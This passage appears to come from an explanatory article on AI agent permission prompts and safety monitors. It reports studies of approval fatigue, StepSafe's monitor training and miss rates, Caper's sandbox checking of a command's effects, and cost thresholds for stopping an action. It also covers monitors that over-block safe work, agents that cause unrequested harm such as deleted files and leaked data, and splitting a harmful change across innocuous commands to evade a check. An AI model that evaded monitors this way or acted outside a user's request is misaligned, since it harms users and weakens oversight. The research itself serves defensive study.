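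Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

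Asking the user less often can therefore prevent more harm. Suppose a dangerous command comes late in a session. If the agent asks about every action, it will ask about this one, but after 50 prompts the user has only a 5% chance of refusing it. Under a more selective rule, the agent asks about only a few actions. If it has an 80% chance of asking about the dangerous one, and a user who has seen few prompts has a 17% chance of refusing it, the user stops the command about 14% of the time (0.8 × 17%).

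The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is in the same direction as the one in the test, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

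Some people respond to frequent permission prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a script's name but not what it would do to the files.

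A high approval rate is weak evidence that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approvals partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver. It recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo an action, so that people can save their attention for actions they can't undo. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found in simulated sessions that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered.

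### Learning when not to stop

*StepSafe*, from October 2026, trains a monitor to intervene in time but not too early. In its main example, an agent needs personal data for a report it has permission to write. A monitor that raises an alarm when the data first appears, at step 1 or 2, blocks the report. If a later step would send the data to someone who shouldn't have it, the monitor can prevent the leak by stopping that step instead.

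Before each action, the monitor reads the task, the access rules, the earlier steps and the proposed action. It then chooses whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop. During training, the score for each choice depends on how close the harm is.

| Point in the episode | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk, or anywhere in a safe episode | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the first sign, before the agent breaks a rule | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
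| When the agent is about to break a rule, but the harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between that step and the last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The training method compares each choice only with other choices at the same point in the same episode, so a correct early decision to continue keeps its credit even if the monitor misses something later. The method also gives safe steps and steps that need intervention equal total weight, because the many routine steps would otherwise dominate training.

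The monitor also learns from its false alarms. The method groups them by the type of action and the problem the monitor reported. Once a group has at least three cases from at least two episodes, the monitor writes a rule explaining when such an action is harmless. The method then tests the rule on up to three of the false alarms and up to five real violations of the same type. It keeps the rule only if the rule clears at least half of the false alarms and none of the violations.

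A copy of the monitor that is given these rules then guides the training of the original, which has to judge without them. When the researchers gave feedback only on violations, the monitor left 77.1% of safe episodes unflagged. Adding the rules raised this to 80.0%, but on the episodes used to measure timing, the share of harmful episodes it missed also rose slightly, from 20.4% to 21.3%.

The main test covered 4,033 episodes from five benchmarks. The table compares two sizes of the monitor with other models.

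| Monitor | Harmful episodes not stopped in time | Safe episodes never flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *StepSafe*, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| *StepSafe*, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |

The smaller version did better than StepGuard on both measures. ShieldAgent missed very little harm but flagged about two-thirds of safe episodes. The two general-purpose models at the bottom, which had no special training for this task, did better overall than either version of *StepSafe*.

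The researchers also made the monitor more lenient by raising its reward from 1 to 1.25 for correctly letting an episode continue. The share of safe episodes it never flagged rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, but the share of harmful ones it failed to stop in time also rose, from 27.6% to 32.4%. At nearly the same miss rate, StepGuard left only 78.5% of safe episodes unflagged. Better training therefore let more safe episodes run without a flag than a change in the threshold alone could have without missing more harm.

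None of these figures measures task completion. The monitor judged recorded episodes, so an agent had no chance to find another way to finish the task after an alarm. The scoring also ignores requests for clarification when the monitor rates the risk below 50 out of 100, although each would interrupt someone in real use. The share of safe episodes that finish without interruption could therefore be lower than 80%. The timing results also rely on step labels from language models, although these labels ranked the monitors almost exactly as the benchmarks' own labels did.

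### Strict about the wrong thing

A stricter limit can reduce both useful work and safety. Suppose that after the billing leak, the company lowers the number of customer records the agent may read in one query from 50 to 5. A routine check that needs 30 records at once now fails. But the agent can still compile the list of overcharged customers from several small queries and save it in the folder it shared with the supplier. The leak depends on who can open the folder, which the limit doesn't measure.

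Qwen3Guard flagged 51% of safe episodes in *StepSafe*'s benchmarks but only 44% of harmful ones. It judges whether text is harmful, while many of the violations in these benchmarks look harmless on their own. Lowering its threshold would catch more harm but also stop even more safe work.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps more than strictness. It uses 102 tasks in which a user asks a coding agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request, files and command but a harmless tool. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, records what changes, and asks a language model whether the user's request covers those changes. If not, Caper undoes the command and tells the agent why.

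They gave the same model different information for its decisions.

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Reading the conversation made the model more cautious, which prevented harm but blocked more safe work. Seeing the effects reduced both harm and blocked safe work, because only the effects distinguish a dangerous task from its safe twin. The agent also safely completed 61% of the dangerous tasks when the model saw the effects, compared with 44% when it saw only the conversation.

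In these tasks, the harm comes from a single command. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split a harmful change across commands that each look harmless, but did not test this. For the billing leak, the useful evidence would be a list of everyone who can read the newly saved file.

### When strictness is worth the cost

Whether to stop an action depends on the chance *p* that it is harmful, the loss *H* if it is, and the cost *C* of stopping it by mistake. Stopping is the better choice on average if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

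*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a mistaken stop costs $20 in lost time. If an action might destroy a $1 million database that has no backup, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.002%. If the worst outcome is losing a scratch file that takes $5 of work to recreate, the chance has to be above 80%. A single threshold for both would be far too loose for the database or far too strict for the file. *SafetyDrift* applies the same idea more roughly, with a separate threshold for each kind of task.

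Caper applies this distinction by letting commands run within the sandbox, where it can undo them. It blocks all outside network access while it tests a command, because it cannot recall data that has left the sandbox. Similarly, Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

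LoopHarness's latch let an attacker halt all work, so a strict rule should have a safe way to lift it. OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards for the long-running model conservative, and loosened them only after seeing them in use.

Fixed limits also make sense when a developer can't trust the running record. If the agent can edit the total, or two sub-agents update it at the same time, a check against the remaining budget is unreliable. A $25 cap on each refund doesn't depend on a total, but it keeps refunds within $500 only if the agent issues at most twenty. The payment system could enforce this by issuing twenty single-use refund codes worth up to $25 each. The company could no longer make $150 refunds automatically, but the limit would hold even if the monitor lost its record.

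A developer can also be strict only about uncertain entries. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system keeps its budget records where the agent can't change them, and assigns each action's type itself instead of accepting the agent's description. When it can't identify the type, it deducts the largest amount assigned to any type that might fit. An unfamiliar but harmless action then uses more of the budget than it should, while familiar actions still use the usual amount.
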